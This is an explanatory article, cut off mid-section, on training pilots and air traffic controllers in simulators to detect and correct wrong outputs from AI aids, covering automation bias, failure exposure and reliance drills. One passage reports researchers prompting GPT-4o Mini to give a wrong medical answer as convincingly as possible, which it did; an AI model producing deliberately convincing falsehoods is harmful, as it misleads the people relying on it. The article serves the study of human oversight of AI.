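# Training pilots and air traffic controllers to catch and correct wrong AI outputs in simulation

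## AI aids in the cockpit and the control room, and how they go wrong

Pilots and air traffic controllers have worked with automation for decades, from autopilots to software that warns of converging aircraft. Some newer tools use machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to many examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Here, an *AI aid* means a system built with machine learning that gives a pilot or controller information, predictions or advice, or that acts under their oversight. Regulators and employers expect pilots and controllers to notice when an AI aid is wrong and correct the situation.

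Pilots and controllers need practice to catch and correct wrong AI outputs, and a simulator is the natural place for it because an output that could kill people in flight does no harm there. It is less clear whether this practice makes them better at correcting real errors. Much of the evidence comes from older, rule-based automation, so it matters what kind of system each experiment used and who took part.

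### The two jobs

An airliner normally has two pilots. One flies, mostly by setting the autopilot, while the other watches the instruments, talks on the radio and reads the checklists. They decide together whether to continue an approach or divert to another airport.

A controller manages a block of airspace called a sector and issues instructions that pilots must follow. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course at NATS, the main British air traffic control provider. Trainees there must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They also agree with neighbouring sectors on where and at what height each aircraft will cross the boundary.

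Traffic managers work in the same organisations as controllers, but they look hours ahead across a whole region and adjust routes and schedules to limit congestion. News coverage tends to blur the two roles, which makes AI in air traffic control sound further along than it is.

### What is in service and what is on trial

Controllers already rely on trajectory prediction, which estimates where each aircraft will be in the coming minutes, and on conflict prediction, which warns when two of those paths come too close. Much of this software is conventional, but machine learning can refine it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) listed predicting climb and descent rates as a use case in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning.

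Conflict-resolution advice goes further by proposing the instruction that would keep two aircraft apart, but it is still at the research stage. In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues, who work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, wrote that no system in use automates controllers' decisions. They add that current tools flag conflicts and predict paths without suggesting what to do. A claim about every control room in the world is hard to check from outside, but several of them work for NATS, and one is a serving controller. The closest candidate they name is ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, which runs on heuristics and is not yet in operation. Even the two agents that Bluebird tested use hand-written rules and an optimisation algorithm, and they control only simulated traffic.

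The most prominent launch of 2026 fits their description. On 21 September the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced SMART, an $875 million tool for planning traffic flow, at three airports around Washington (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). It uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, SMART is meant to cut delays, not to improve safety, and FAA staff are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. By November the tool had reached Atlanta (Hurt, *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026).

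Traffic managers use SMART. Controllers still separate the aircraft, as the head of the company behind SMART stressed in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix* (2026). Airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, already use the same company's Flyways software at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. A poor forecast from such a tool could still leave a controller with a busier sector than anyone planned for. The controllers' union told WWNO that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not judge the effect on its members.

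Speech recognition turns radio calls into text, so that software can, for example, compare a pilot's read-back with the controller's instruction. Its status as a live aid is less clear, but it probably falls under the assistance to aircrew and controllers that EASA (2026) described as "already being explored" in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

In the cockpit nearly everything is on trial:

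- **Runway detection.** A camera and a trained model find the runway and guide the approach. EASA examined a visual landing system of this kind with the company Daedalean.
- **Diversion advice.** The European research project HAIKU built a prototype that weighs runway length, fuel, distance and passengers' connections, and proposes an alternative airport. HAIKU also has a cockpit aid that directs a startled pilot to the right instruments, and an assistant for controllers who run an airport tower remotely. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) places all three at a relatively early design stage. Licensed pilots and controllers have tried the prototypes in *human-in-the-loop simulations*, in which real operators fly the aircraft or work the traffic while researchers control and record events.
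- **Decision support and manual search.** FOR-DEC AI, which helps a crew compare options, was a finalist in a competition at EASA's September conference, as AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported. Stanford University and the US Air Force tested a tablet assistant that searches technical manuals during an emergency. Twenty-four test-pilot students flew a Learjet with and without it, and according to FlightGlobal's *US Air Force partners with Stanford University to test cockpit AI* the researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026.

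Commercial interest in cockpit AI is well ahead of regulatory approval. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, counted more than a dozen companies working on AI-related cockpit products, but EASA's general rules for AI were still in draft in September 2026. The agency already applies its guidance to individual certification projects through "special conditions", but the 2024 guidance keeps machine learning out of the most safety-critical classes of software for now. Early aids will therefore mostly inform and advise, leaving the person using them as the main check on their outputs.

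### Who decides and who acts

EASA's 2024 guidance sorts AI systems into levels by how they divide decisions and actions between person and machine. The scheme covers only systems that contain a machine-learning model, so it excludes today's conventional autopilots.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The person, with information or predictions from the system | The person | A predicted climb rate |
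| 1B, assistance | The person, with options or a recommendation from the system | The person | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A, cooperation | The person, or the system under the person's direction | The system; the person can override every action | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B, collaboration | The person and the system share decisions | Either, with tasks changing hands during the flight | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |

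At Level 3, the system decides and acts, and a person either can step in only when safety requires it (3A) or is not involved (3B). In June, EASA (2026) published a draft extending its guidance to this level.

The line between Levels 1B and 2A is less clear than the table suggests. EASA's overview assigns every Level 1 action to the person, but a later note allows some automatic execution at Level 1. Level 2A also includes systems that only carry out a course of action the person chose.

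For training, the practical difference between the levels is what an error has already done by the time someone notices it. A wrong suggestion at Level 1 causes harm only through what the person does or fails to do, but at Level 2 the AI may already have started turning the aircraft. HAIKU's remote-tower assistant is at Level 2 because it can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them.

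### How a wrong output differs from a broken instrument

When a conventional sensor fails in a well-designed system, a monitor detects the lost signal or a disagreement between two sensors, and a warning flag appears or the autopilot disconnects. Safety engineers organise their work around failures like this. EASA explains that conventional assessments treat only hardware as liable to random failure and rely on a disciplined development process to keep errors out of software.

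A trained model can be wrong even when every component is working properly. It computes answers using statistical relationships learned from its training data, even for input unlike anything in that data, and those answers appear in the usual place and format. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data among the conditions that can affect a model's behaviour. EASA uses the term *operational domain* for the conditions a system is designed for, and developers must work out what happens when inputs fall outside it. The 2024 guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval, so these models cannot correct their errors by learning in service.

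In a hypothetical case, a runway-detection aid was trained mostly on images taken in good light. A crew approaches into a low sun just after rain, when glare hides the runway markings and the parallel taxiway stands out sharply. The aid draws its runway outline around the taxiway, as crisply as usual and with no warning flag. The crew can still catch the error because the outline does not match the instrument landing system, a radio beam aligned with the runway. Comparing the two is *verification*, which means checking an output against information that does not come from the aid. The crew then takes *corrective action* by rejecting the guidance, climbing away if necessary, and making another approach by a different method.

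In the control room, a prediction tool can miss a conflict by overestimating how fast an aircraft will climb. Suppose aircraft A is climbing through 27,000 feet, and in five minutes its path will cross that of aircraft B, which is level at 33,000. The tool expects A to climb at 1,600 feet per minute and reach the crossing at 35,000 feet, 2,000 feet above B, so it gives no warning. But A is unusually heavy and the air is warm, so A climbs at only 1,100 feet per minute. It will reach the crossing at 32,500 feet, 500 feet below B, which is half the required vertical separation.

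After two minutes the radar display shows A at 29,200 feet instead of the predicted 30,200. A controller who checks the display has time to stop the climb at 32,000 feet. A careful controller might not have needed this clue, having cleared A only to 32,000 feet until it had passed B. Carvell and colleagues describe how NATS teaches trainees to work this way, issuing instructions that keep aircraft safe even if no further instruction follows.

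An *erroneous output* can be false, like the taxiway outline, missing, like the warning about A and B, or late, like a correct conflict alert that leaves too little time for a turn. It can also be unsafe to follow even though every fact behind it is true. For example, a diversion aid might recommend an airport with a long runway and good weather now, when a thunderstorm will reach it at the same time as the aircraft. In any of these cases, the system may or may not report a fault.

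Language models fabricate statements that read as fluently as true ones. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* treats European law as barring language models from safety-critical systems for this reason. This interpretation looks too strong, since EASA's AI roadmap includes them among the techniques EASA plans to cover.

Conventional automation has also misled crews without warning them, as several accidents have shown, and this is the main reason older experiments remain relevant. Machine learning errors need not be silent, because some models can estimate their own uncertainty, and EASA notes that a monitoring function could use those estimates. Such a monitor helps only when the estimates are sound, which is hardest to guarantee in unfamiliar conditions.

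### What people do with a wrong output

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways human oversight fails. The person does not detect the wrong output, or detects it but does not intervene effectively. Four older terms from automation research describe failures of detection more closely.

An **omission error** is a failure to act because the aid gave no warning. For example, a controller might let aircraft A keep climbing because the conflict tool shows no alert.

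A **commission error** is following an aid's wrong advice. A crew that diverts towards the thunderstorm on the aid's recommendation makes one.

**Complacency** means checking an automated function less often than its reliability and the stakes call for. For example, a pilot might compare the runway outline with the radio beam on every approach in the first month, but rarely do so after seeing fifty correct outlines. Seldom checking a highly reliable aid on a trivial matter is a sensible use of time, so calling a pilot complacent requires some standard for how much checking was enough.

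**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. For example, a crew might read the aid's ranking of airports and never open the weather reports that would have changed the order.

An observer can record the two errors directly. Complacency and automation bias are explanations for them, but either error can occur without complacency or bias. For example, a crew may check the weather reports and still fly towards a storm because the forecast is also wrong, in which case more checking would not have helped.

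Operators can also make the opposite mistake, *wrongful rejection*, which means refusing a correct output, for instance ignoring a real conflict warning because the last three were false. EASA warns that operators may under-trust systems as well as over-trust them. A course that taught trainees to distrust everything would reduce commission errors but could still leave them worse off, so a fair test has to include both correct and wrong outputs.

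### The two kinds of simulator

In a flight simulator session, a crew sits in a replica cockpit with working controls and a computer-generated view through the windows. An instructor at a separate console sets the weather and traffic, introduces failures, and can freeze or repeat a scene. The crew and instructor usually discuss the session afterwards.

A controller simulation needs people for the trainee to talk to, but not a moving cabin. On the five-month NATS course that Carvell and colleagues describe, trainees work through about 30 exercises in an invented sector called Medway, using a radar display and recording their instructions on paper strips. A *pseudo-pilot* plays the pilots of all the aircraft and answers by voice, as over a real radio. Instructors grade each exercise on six areas of competence, including safety, planning and communication. Trainees do not see the examination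 exercises in advance. This precaution also matters for exercises that contain an AI failure, because a trainee who has already met the failure may remember it rather than catch it.

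## Why people miss wrong outputs, and which causes training can reach

To correct a wrong output, a pilot or controller has to check it, recognise that it is wrong, act on that knowledge, and bring the flight or the traffic back to a safe state. A course that strengthens one of these steps will therefore achieve little if trainees mostly fail at another.

### From checking to recovery

The controller whose prediction tool overestimates how fast aircraft A will climb can fail in several ways. She may never compare A's height with the prediction, which is a failure to check. She may see A at 29,200 feet without registering that the tool had predicted 30,200, which is a failure to recognise. She may notice the shortfall but stop the climb too late. Or she may stop it in time but then turn A into the path of a third aircraft, so the recovery fails.

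McBride, Rogers and Fisk reviewed research on how people manage automation errors and divided the work into detecting, understanding and correcting them. Understanding is worth listing separately because people often skip it. Nikolic and Sarter (2007), in *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, put 12 airline pilots through a one-hour simulator flight with three events likely to cause mistakes with conventional cockpit automation. The pilots often noticed a problem late. They rarely worked out its cause, because they were short of time or did not know the system well enough. Many then used generic, inefficient recovery methods and relied on high levels of automation to manage the consequences. A crew that doubts an aid's runway outline can climb away without knowing what caused the error, but if they never find out, they may trust the same aid on the next approach.

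A little arithmetic shows how the steps combine. Let *c* be the chance that the person checks the output, *d* the chance that someone who checks recognises the error, and *a* the chance that someone who recognises it acts in time and restores safe conditions. Then:

chance of correction = *c* × *d* × *a*

Each factor is the chance of completing one step given success at the step before, so the formula does not assume the steps are independent. When the aid has missed something and shows no output, *c* is the chance that the person looks at the underlying situation anyway.

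The numbers in this example are invented. A crew uses a runway-detection aid at an airport with a radio beam, which gives them an independent check. They compare the aid's runway outline with the beam on 30% of approaches (*c* = 0.3). When they compare, they recognise a wrong outline 80% of the time (*d* = 0.8). When they recognise one, they break off the approach in time in 90% of cases (*a* = 0.9). Their chance of correcting a wrong outline is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.22. If a course persuaded them to compare on 70% of approaches, the chance would rise to about 0.50. If it instead taught them to always break off in time after recognising a wrong outline (*a* = 1), the chance would rise only to 0.24.

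At an airfield with no radio beam, the same crew can compare the outline only with the view through the glare. They recognise a wrong outline 30% of the time, because their only clue is that it looks odd. Their chance of correcting it is 0.08 before the course and 0.19 after it. Even if they checked every time and never fumbled a go-around, their chance would reach only 0.30, because they would still miss 70% of wrong outlines, so they need a second source of information.

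The model can mislead because the example holds *d* fixed while *c* rises. People who check more often because a course told them to may check less attentively. If *d* fell from 0.8 to 0.6 as *c* rose to 0.7, the first crew would end at 0.38 instead of 0.50.

### Why people stop checking

The most influential explanation of missed errors concerns attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention. A controller with six aircraft on the radio gains more, most of the time, from attending to them than from rechecking a tool that has been right all morning. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does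 not remove it. They found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, which is a problem for cockpits that rely on the second pilot as a safeguard. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, a strong claim that experiments on failure exposure have tested.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe two feedback loops in which a person's experience with an aid changes how much they trust it, their trust changes how much they check, and their checking affects what they experience next. In the first loop, correct outputs build trust and the person puts less effort into checking. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, which reinforces the reduced checking. In the second, a failure lowers trust and the person checks more. But someone who has stopped checking will also miss the failures that would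 have made them start checking again, unless those failures do visible harm.

Reichenbach and her co-authors tested the loops on 88 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A rule-based aid diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once the student approved. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs, and the researchers had warned all of them to check every one.

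Trust changed much as the loops predict. It rose while the aid was right and fell sharply after a wrong diagnosis, and students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust they had lost after an early failure. Checking changed far less: students who had met no failure opened 92.0% of the readings they needed, compared with 97.4% for students who had met one at the start, and neither figure changed significantly over two hours. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow a wrong one than students who had seen five.

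So the experiment supports the second loop better than the first. Good experience raised trust but did not visibly reduce checking. Perhaps two hours is too short for that to happen, particularly when a check takes a few clicks and the warning is recent. An airline pilot may use the same aid for years. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article on medical decision support, people are least likely to catch errors when a system has been generally reliable, they are under pressure from several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. These conditions are closer to working life than those in the experiment.

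Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, warns that trust and behaviour often correlate only weakly. People use tools they distrust when the workload or a supervisor leaves them little choice, and they ignore trusted tools if they enjoy doing the task themselves. An instructor therefore learns little from a trust questionnaire about whether trainees will check a tool's outputs.

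### Looking without seeing

Eleven of the 88 students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the experiment, and the researchers traced how each came to do it. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had just looked at, and three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, approved it anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

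These numbers are small, but the successful students did much better. Of the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. Reichenbach and colleagues also report that in earlier studies with the same kind of task, up to half of the people who followed wrong advice had looked at all the information that disproved it.

This means that a checklist item such as "compare outline with beam" can make people check more often without helping them recognise more errors. An instructor who records only whether the pilot looked at the instrument would not know whether the pilot recognised an error. It would be better to have trainees say what the second source shows before they accept the output, because they would have to read it to answer.

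Wrong advice may be even harder to recognize when it comes from a language model. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) argues that a coherent written recommendation reduces the effort people put into forming an alternative view, which makes them more likely to accept the recommendation uncritically.

### The first failure

People respond especially badly the first time an aid that has always been right goes wrong, which researchers call the *first-failure effect*. In the experiment with students, nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail before.

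The kind of failure matters too. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) gave participants in a process-control simulation a perfect aid for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid either gave wrong advice or gave none. Participants whose advice disappeared took longer and made somewhat less accurate diagnoses, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

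This ranking may not apply to every aviation tool. Someone who expects advice and receives none has a cue to start working the problem out. A conflict-warning tool that misses a conflict gives no such cue, because it is also silent when the traffic is safe.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives three reasons people respond poorly when automation fails: they do not notice the failure, do not understand what the system is doing, or have lost the manual skill that the automation replaced. He compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it stands, because the more of a task it takes over, the more it helps when it works and the worse people do when it fails. In one test, participants steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, with the help of a guidance line, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After six correct runs, the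 line led into a table on the seventh. The autopilot gave the best results on the correct runs but the worst on the seventh. The guidance line alone gave better results than manual control when it was correct and did little harm when it was wrong.

That result is relevant to EASA's distinction between aids that inform and aids that act. A pilot who follows a guidance line is still flying and has a reason to look outside. If an autopilot follows the line instead, the pilot watching it has less to do and is slower to notice a problem, and startle may slow the response further.

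Training can target the first-failure effect by having trainees experience their first failure in a simulator, which Wickens compares to inoculation. The protection may not extend to every type of error. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that trainees who had experienced missed alarms made fewer omission errors but no fewer commission errors.

### Better discrimination or more suspicion

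The formula *c* × *d* × *a* covers only wrong outputs, so it needs to be paired with a count of correct outputs that people reject. Some researchers call these rejections *disuse*, as *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) does.

In signal detection theory, each output gives the person a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap because some errors look normal and some correct outputs look odd. The person rejects an output when the impression passes a threshold. Becoming more suspicious only lowers that threshold, so the person catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. If the person instead learns to *discriminate*, or tell wrong outputs from correct ones, the overlap shrinks and they can catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs.

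Suppose an aid produces 1,000 outputs, five of them wrong. Before training, an operator catches 60% of the wrong outputs and rejects 2% of the correct ones. After training, the rates are 80% and 10%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, out of 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Correct outputs rejected, out of 995 | about 20 | about 100 |
| Share of all rejections that were justified | 13% | 4% |
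| Discrimination (*d′*) | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The operator catches one more error but also rejects about 80 more correct outputs. Reporting only the first row would make this look like a success.

The last row measures how far apart the two groups lie, in standard deviations. Its formula is *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrongful rejection rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Before training, *d′* is 0.25 + 2.05, or 2.3, and afterwards it is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.1. If only the threshold had dropped, an 80% catch rate would have come with about 7% wrongful rejections. The rate here is 10%, so the operator has become more suspicious and also slightly worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones. An operator who reached an 80% catch rate while keeping wrongful rejections at 2% would score 2.9 and would have become better at telling them apart.

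In this example, more suspicion reduces total harm if a missed error does more than 80 times the harm of a wrongful rejection. That could well be true for a runway outline, because a needless go-around uses some fuel and a few minutes, while a landing on an occupied taxiway could kill hundreds of people. More suspicion is much harder to justify for conflict warnings, since a controller who dismisses a correct one may cause the collision the tool was meant to prevent. Operators who come to expect false outputs may also ignore the aid or switch it off, which Wickens calls the "cry wolf" effect.

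Experiments outside aviation show how weakly people can discriminate between right and wrong outputs. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants received automated advice on how to steer a ship clear of another vessel. They followed it 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong, a *d′* of only about 0.5. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), people who monitored an algorithm's estimates of others' performance were slightly less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors (60%) than those with smaller errors (64%).

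Verification can turn suspicion into an ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. A pilot who doubts a correct outline can check it against the beam, see that the two agree, and accept the outline after a delay of a few seconds. With nothing to check it against, the pilot can only accept or reject the outline on a feeling.

### Showing how the aid works

Designers can address the same problem through *transparency*, which means showing the person what an aid is doing and why. The display may show the reasoning behind a recommendation, the system's confidence in it, or just the data used to produce it.

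Wickens reports a review of 15 studies, 12 of which found that transparency reduced the effects of an automation failure. None found that it made them worse. In his most relevant example for controllers, 48 people with air traffic control experience used a simulated aid that advised them how to resolve conflicts. The aid was right for several blocks of traffic and then recommended a manoeuvre that led into another aircraft. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the traffic from the side, so they could see climbs and descents as lines instead of reading heights as numbers. This display improved routine performance a little and made the effects of the first failure much smaller.

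The extra display gave controllers a clear view of the traffic, so they could check the advice themselves, but it did not explain how the aid reasoned. In the step model, it probably raised both *c* and *d*, because it made checking quicker and the second conflict easier to see. This is encouraging for AI aids, because a designer can display raw data without being able to explain how a trained model works.

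Other results are less favourable. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. That review looked at overall performance, whereas the other looked at what happens when the aid fails. A count of favourable studies also doesn't measure the size of the benefit. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency typically helps people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but that some studies find no benefit and others find that it makes people more inclined to agree with the advice.

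In signal-detection terms, that inclination to agree is a raised threshold, the opposite of an overly suspicious trainee's. A displayed reason can make bad advice more persuasive. In the ship-steering study, participants followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time with transparency and 51.3% without it, although the difference was not statistically significant. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that with transparency, participants verified advice less and their decisions were no more accurate. They also stopped taking extra time over high-risk decisions. The study describes this as a gain in efficiency, which is fair when accuracy holds up, but it would be a worrying habit in a cockpit where the explanation and the advice came from the same faulty input.

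In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to assign uninhabited vehicles to missions. They used the automation's advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. Transparency helped in general but did not make up for the shorter time limit.

Transparency and training overlap. For Wickens, a lesson on how an aid works and when it is likely to fail is transparency delivered before use. Such a lesson takes up no display space, but the person has to remember it at the right moment. Training and transparent displays probably work best together. A pilot who has learned that the runway aid is unreliable in low sun knows when to check the display, and a well-designed display makes that check useful.

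### Which remedy reaches which step

Four kinds of training follow from all this, and each acts mainly on particular steps.

| Training | What it can improve | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the aid's limits | Checking at the right moments; recognising typical errors | Spare attention when the workload is high |
| Practice in verification | Checking, and reading the second source properly | A second source where none exists |
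| Failure exposure | Checking, by showing that the aid really can fail; coping with the first failure | Experience of failures that nobody thought to simulate |
| Manual skill | Acting in time and recovering | A reason to suspect the aid in the first place |

Manual practice, the familiar remedy in the last row, helps pilots respond to an error but not notice it. Even a pilot who flies very well by hand will follow a crisp outline to a taxiway if nothing prompts a check. But a pilot who is out of practice may recognise the error and still be unable to fly the approach without the aid, which is why Wickens lists lost skill among the causes of poor responses.

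Knowing an aid's specific limits may help people tell wrong outputs from right ones more than general warnings do. A warning that the aid can be wrong gives no reason to doubt any one of 1,000 outputs more than another. A controller who knows that the aid overestimates the climb of heavy aircraft on warm days can check those outputs carefully and leave most of the rest alone. This works only if the developer knows where the model is weak and tells users, which is harder to guarantee for a trained model than for written rules.

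Training cannot fix some causes. Only designers can add an independent source of information or present existing data so that someone can compare it at a glance. Managers decide how many aircraft and tasks a controller handles at once. Complacency grows when tasks compete for attention, so if managers cut staff because the aid is reliable, they also make it less likely that anyone will check it.

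Designers could also have the aid signal when it is unsure, as Wickens and colleagues recommended after their 2015 experiment. But Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found that confidence information did not help participants use advice more accurately, while showing them more of the reasoning did. A conflict alert that arrives too late for a turn makes *a* nearly zero, however well the controller has trained.

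## How a simulation exposes trainees to AI failures

A trainee can only practise catching errors if the AI aid makes some. *Failure exposure* is training with an aid that instructors have set up to fail. Which steps the trainee practises depends on what the aid gets wrong, how convincing the error is and when it appears, and careless choices about these can leave the trainee practising nothing useful.

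### Choosing the error

The best errors to simulate are those the aid has already made. If developers know that a runway-detection model performs poorly when the sun is low, the first exercise should have a low sun. For aids still in development, designers can take errors from test reports. Carvell and colleagues report that the instructors who graded Project Bluebird's two agents noted an unsafe instruction and several failures to ensure separation. A designer could build an exercise around each. A course should also include several kinds of error, because in Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's experiment, practice with missed alarms did not protect trainees against wrong advice.

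The trainee must be able to catch the error. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call people over-reliant when they follow AI advice on a problem they would solve more effectively alone. Instructors can therefore test a planned exercise by giving the same traffic to similar trainees without the AI. If most of them also miss the conflict, the traffic is too hard for the exercise to show much about whether a trainee who follows the bad advice is over-reliant.

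A simulated error is useful only if it is plausible enough to test trainees and large enough to be worth catching. Hunter and colleagues suggest using a range of errors when nobody knows how subtle they should be, since missing a gross error is a stronger sign of over-reliance than missing a subtle one. They also show how easily a language model can supply errors. They told GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer a medical question wrongly and as convincingly as possible, and it confidently matched a heart sound to the wrong disease.

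A model instructed to deceive may be more persuasive than the same model making an ordinary mistake, and its errors may cluster in different places. Trainees could end up learning to spot deliberate deception rather than the ordinary mistakes they will meet at work.

### How often, when and with what warning

If an AI aid is wrong once in 500 outputs and gives 20 outputs per exercise, a trainee would see one error every 25 exercises on average, and 25 exercises is most of the basic course at NATS. Instructors therefore have to raise the error rate, but a trainee who sees a failure in every session will soon check everything because they know it is a test. Hunter and colleagues suggest altering about one in every thousand AI-drafted emails for doctors at work, but one or two questions in a test of 50 to 100. A simulator course could put several failures in some sessions and none in others,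 without telling trainees which sessions contain them.

Timing determines what kind of failure the trainee experiences. An error after a long run of correct outputs reproduces the first-failure effect. An error in the first week works more like a warning, because the trainee has not yet built up much trust. Workload matters too. For drills during real work, Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager secretly choose moments that avoid emergencies. A simulator instructor can instead insert the error when two pilots call at once and a controller in the neighbouring sector telephones. It makes sense to start beginners in quiet traffic, where they have time to see what went wrong, but catching errors there is weak evidence that they will catch them in busy traffic.

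Trainees may know nothing about a coming failure, know that the aid sometimes fails, or know that it will fail that day. Telling them it will fail that day is fine for a first lesson but makes a test useless, so researchers have tried unpredictable scenarios with airline pilots. Even without a warning, people expect trouble in a simulator, so detection rates there are probably higher than in normal work. Hunter and colleagues worry that staff who may be tricked at any moment will become anxious. An employer can reduce this anxiety by telling everyone that drills happen and keeping only the dates secret.

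### What the trainee can see, and for how long

The simulation must include information that contradicts the wrong output. If a script moves the runway outline onto the taxiway, the radio beam and the view outside must still match the true runway. An instructor can easily remove this contradiction by mistake. Feeding a false height into the simulator's central data corrupts both the aid and the altimeters, so the crew has no discrepancy to catch. Simulators can also add cues that do not exist in real operations. If the screen flickers whenever the instructor loads a failure, trainees will learn to watch for the flicker.

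Bluebird's simulator shows a neater way to create a contradiction. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how it gives AI agents a wind forecast but hides the "true" wind that moves the aircraft. In training, an aid could likewise predict an aircraft's position from the forecast. If an unexpected tailwind carried the aircraft past that position, the trainee could see the difference on the radar.

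The designer sets how long a trainee has to catch the error by working backwards from the moment of harm, subtracting the time needed to speak an instruction, hear it read back, and let the aircraft respond. The remaining time must be long enough for a competent person to notice the error and decide what to do.

Before anyone runs the exercise, the designer should also write down every cue and when it appears. Cues look obvious once people know the outcome, and an instructor working from memory may blame a trainee for missing something that was barely visible. With the list, the instructor can stop the replay at each cue and ask what it showed.

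### Scripted errors and real ones

The instructor can script an error by writing the false output in advance and having the simulator display it at a set moment. Every trainee sees the same error with the same cues, so their results are comparable. But a script contains only failures that somebody thought of, and it may lack the signs that accompany real ones, such as a falling confidence score or advice that keeps changing.

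The alternative is to connect the real model to the simulator and put it in conditions where it performs poorly. Its errors are then authentic, but the instructor cannot control them. The model may make no error at all, or it may fail in a different way for each trainee. Aids that use cameras have a further problem, because a model trained on photographs of runways may misread computer-generated ones for reasons that would never arise in flight.

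Designers can get most of the realism of live failures and most of the control of scripted ones by running the real model without trainees, collecting its failures, and replaying the best of them as scripts. According to Pepper and colleagues, Bluebird's simulator runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so 1,000 hours of traffic would take about 20 hours. An aid that failed once in 100 hours of traffic would produce about ten failures in that run, each recorded with the traffic that caused it.

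Prediction errors are not rare. Pepper and colleagues compared two predictors with a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s. The industry's standard model misjudged the rate of descent by 1,009 feet per minute on average. Their own version, which learns from local traffic, was off by 566 feet per minute. An instructor who wants a realistic wrong prediction can take one from either model instead of inventing it.

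### Methods that already exist

The **reliance drill** is the most direct method. Someone secretly places mistakes in the AI assistance a person receives, and the person passes by recognising and rejecting them. Hunter and colleagues modelled it on the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff, and they set out five steps:

1. Decide how to impair the AI, given what the organisation cares about most.
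2. Assess the risk, and choose between surprise at work and a separate training environment.
3. Run the drill.
4. Check for harm afterwards, including harm to morale, and debrief people so that they do not swing to rejecting everything.
5. Correct over-reliance, first with a simple warning, then with a course for people who keep missing errors.

If many people fail the drill, Hunter and colleagues would change the work instead of the workers, for example by adding safeguards or, at the extreme, removing the AI. They are wary of drills in live work that involves time pressure or irreversible decisions. Flying and air traffic control involve both, so their drills belong in a simulator.

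One weakness of the drill is that it does not record whether a trainee who accepted the AI's mistake had checked the output first. Telling trainees to be more vigilant will not help much if they looked at the right information and missed the error.

**Read-back insertion** trains controllers to notice when a pilot repeats an instruction wrongly. *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (Zuluaga-Gomez, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) describes software that plays the pilot. It turns the trainee's speech into text, picks out the aircraft, command and value, then composes and speaks a reply. An optional module can alter the reply with a probability the instructor sets, so that "turn right" is read back as "turning left".

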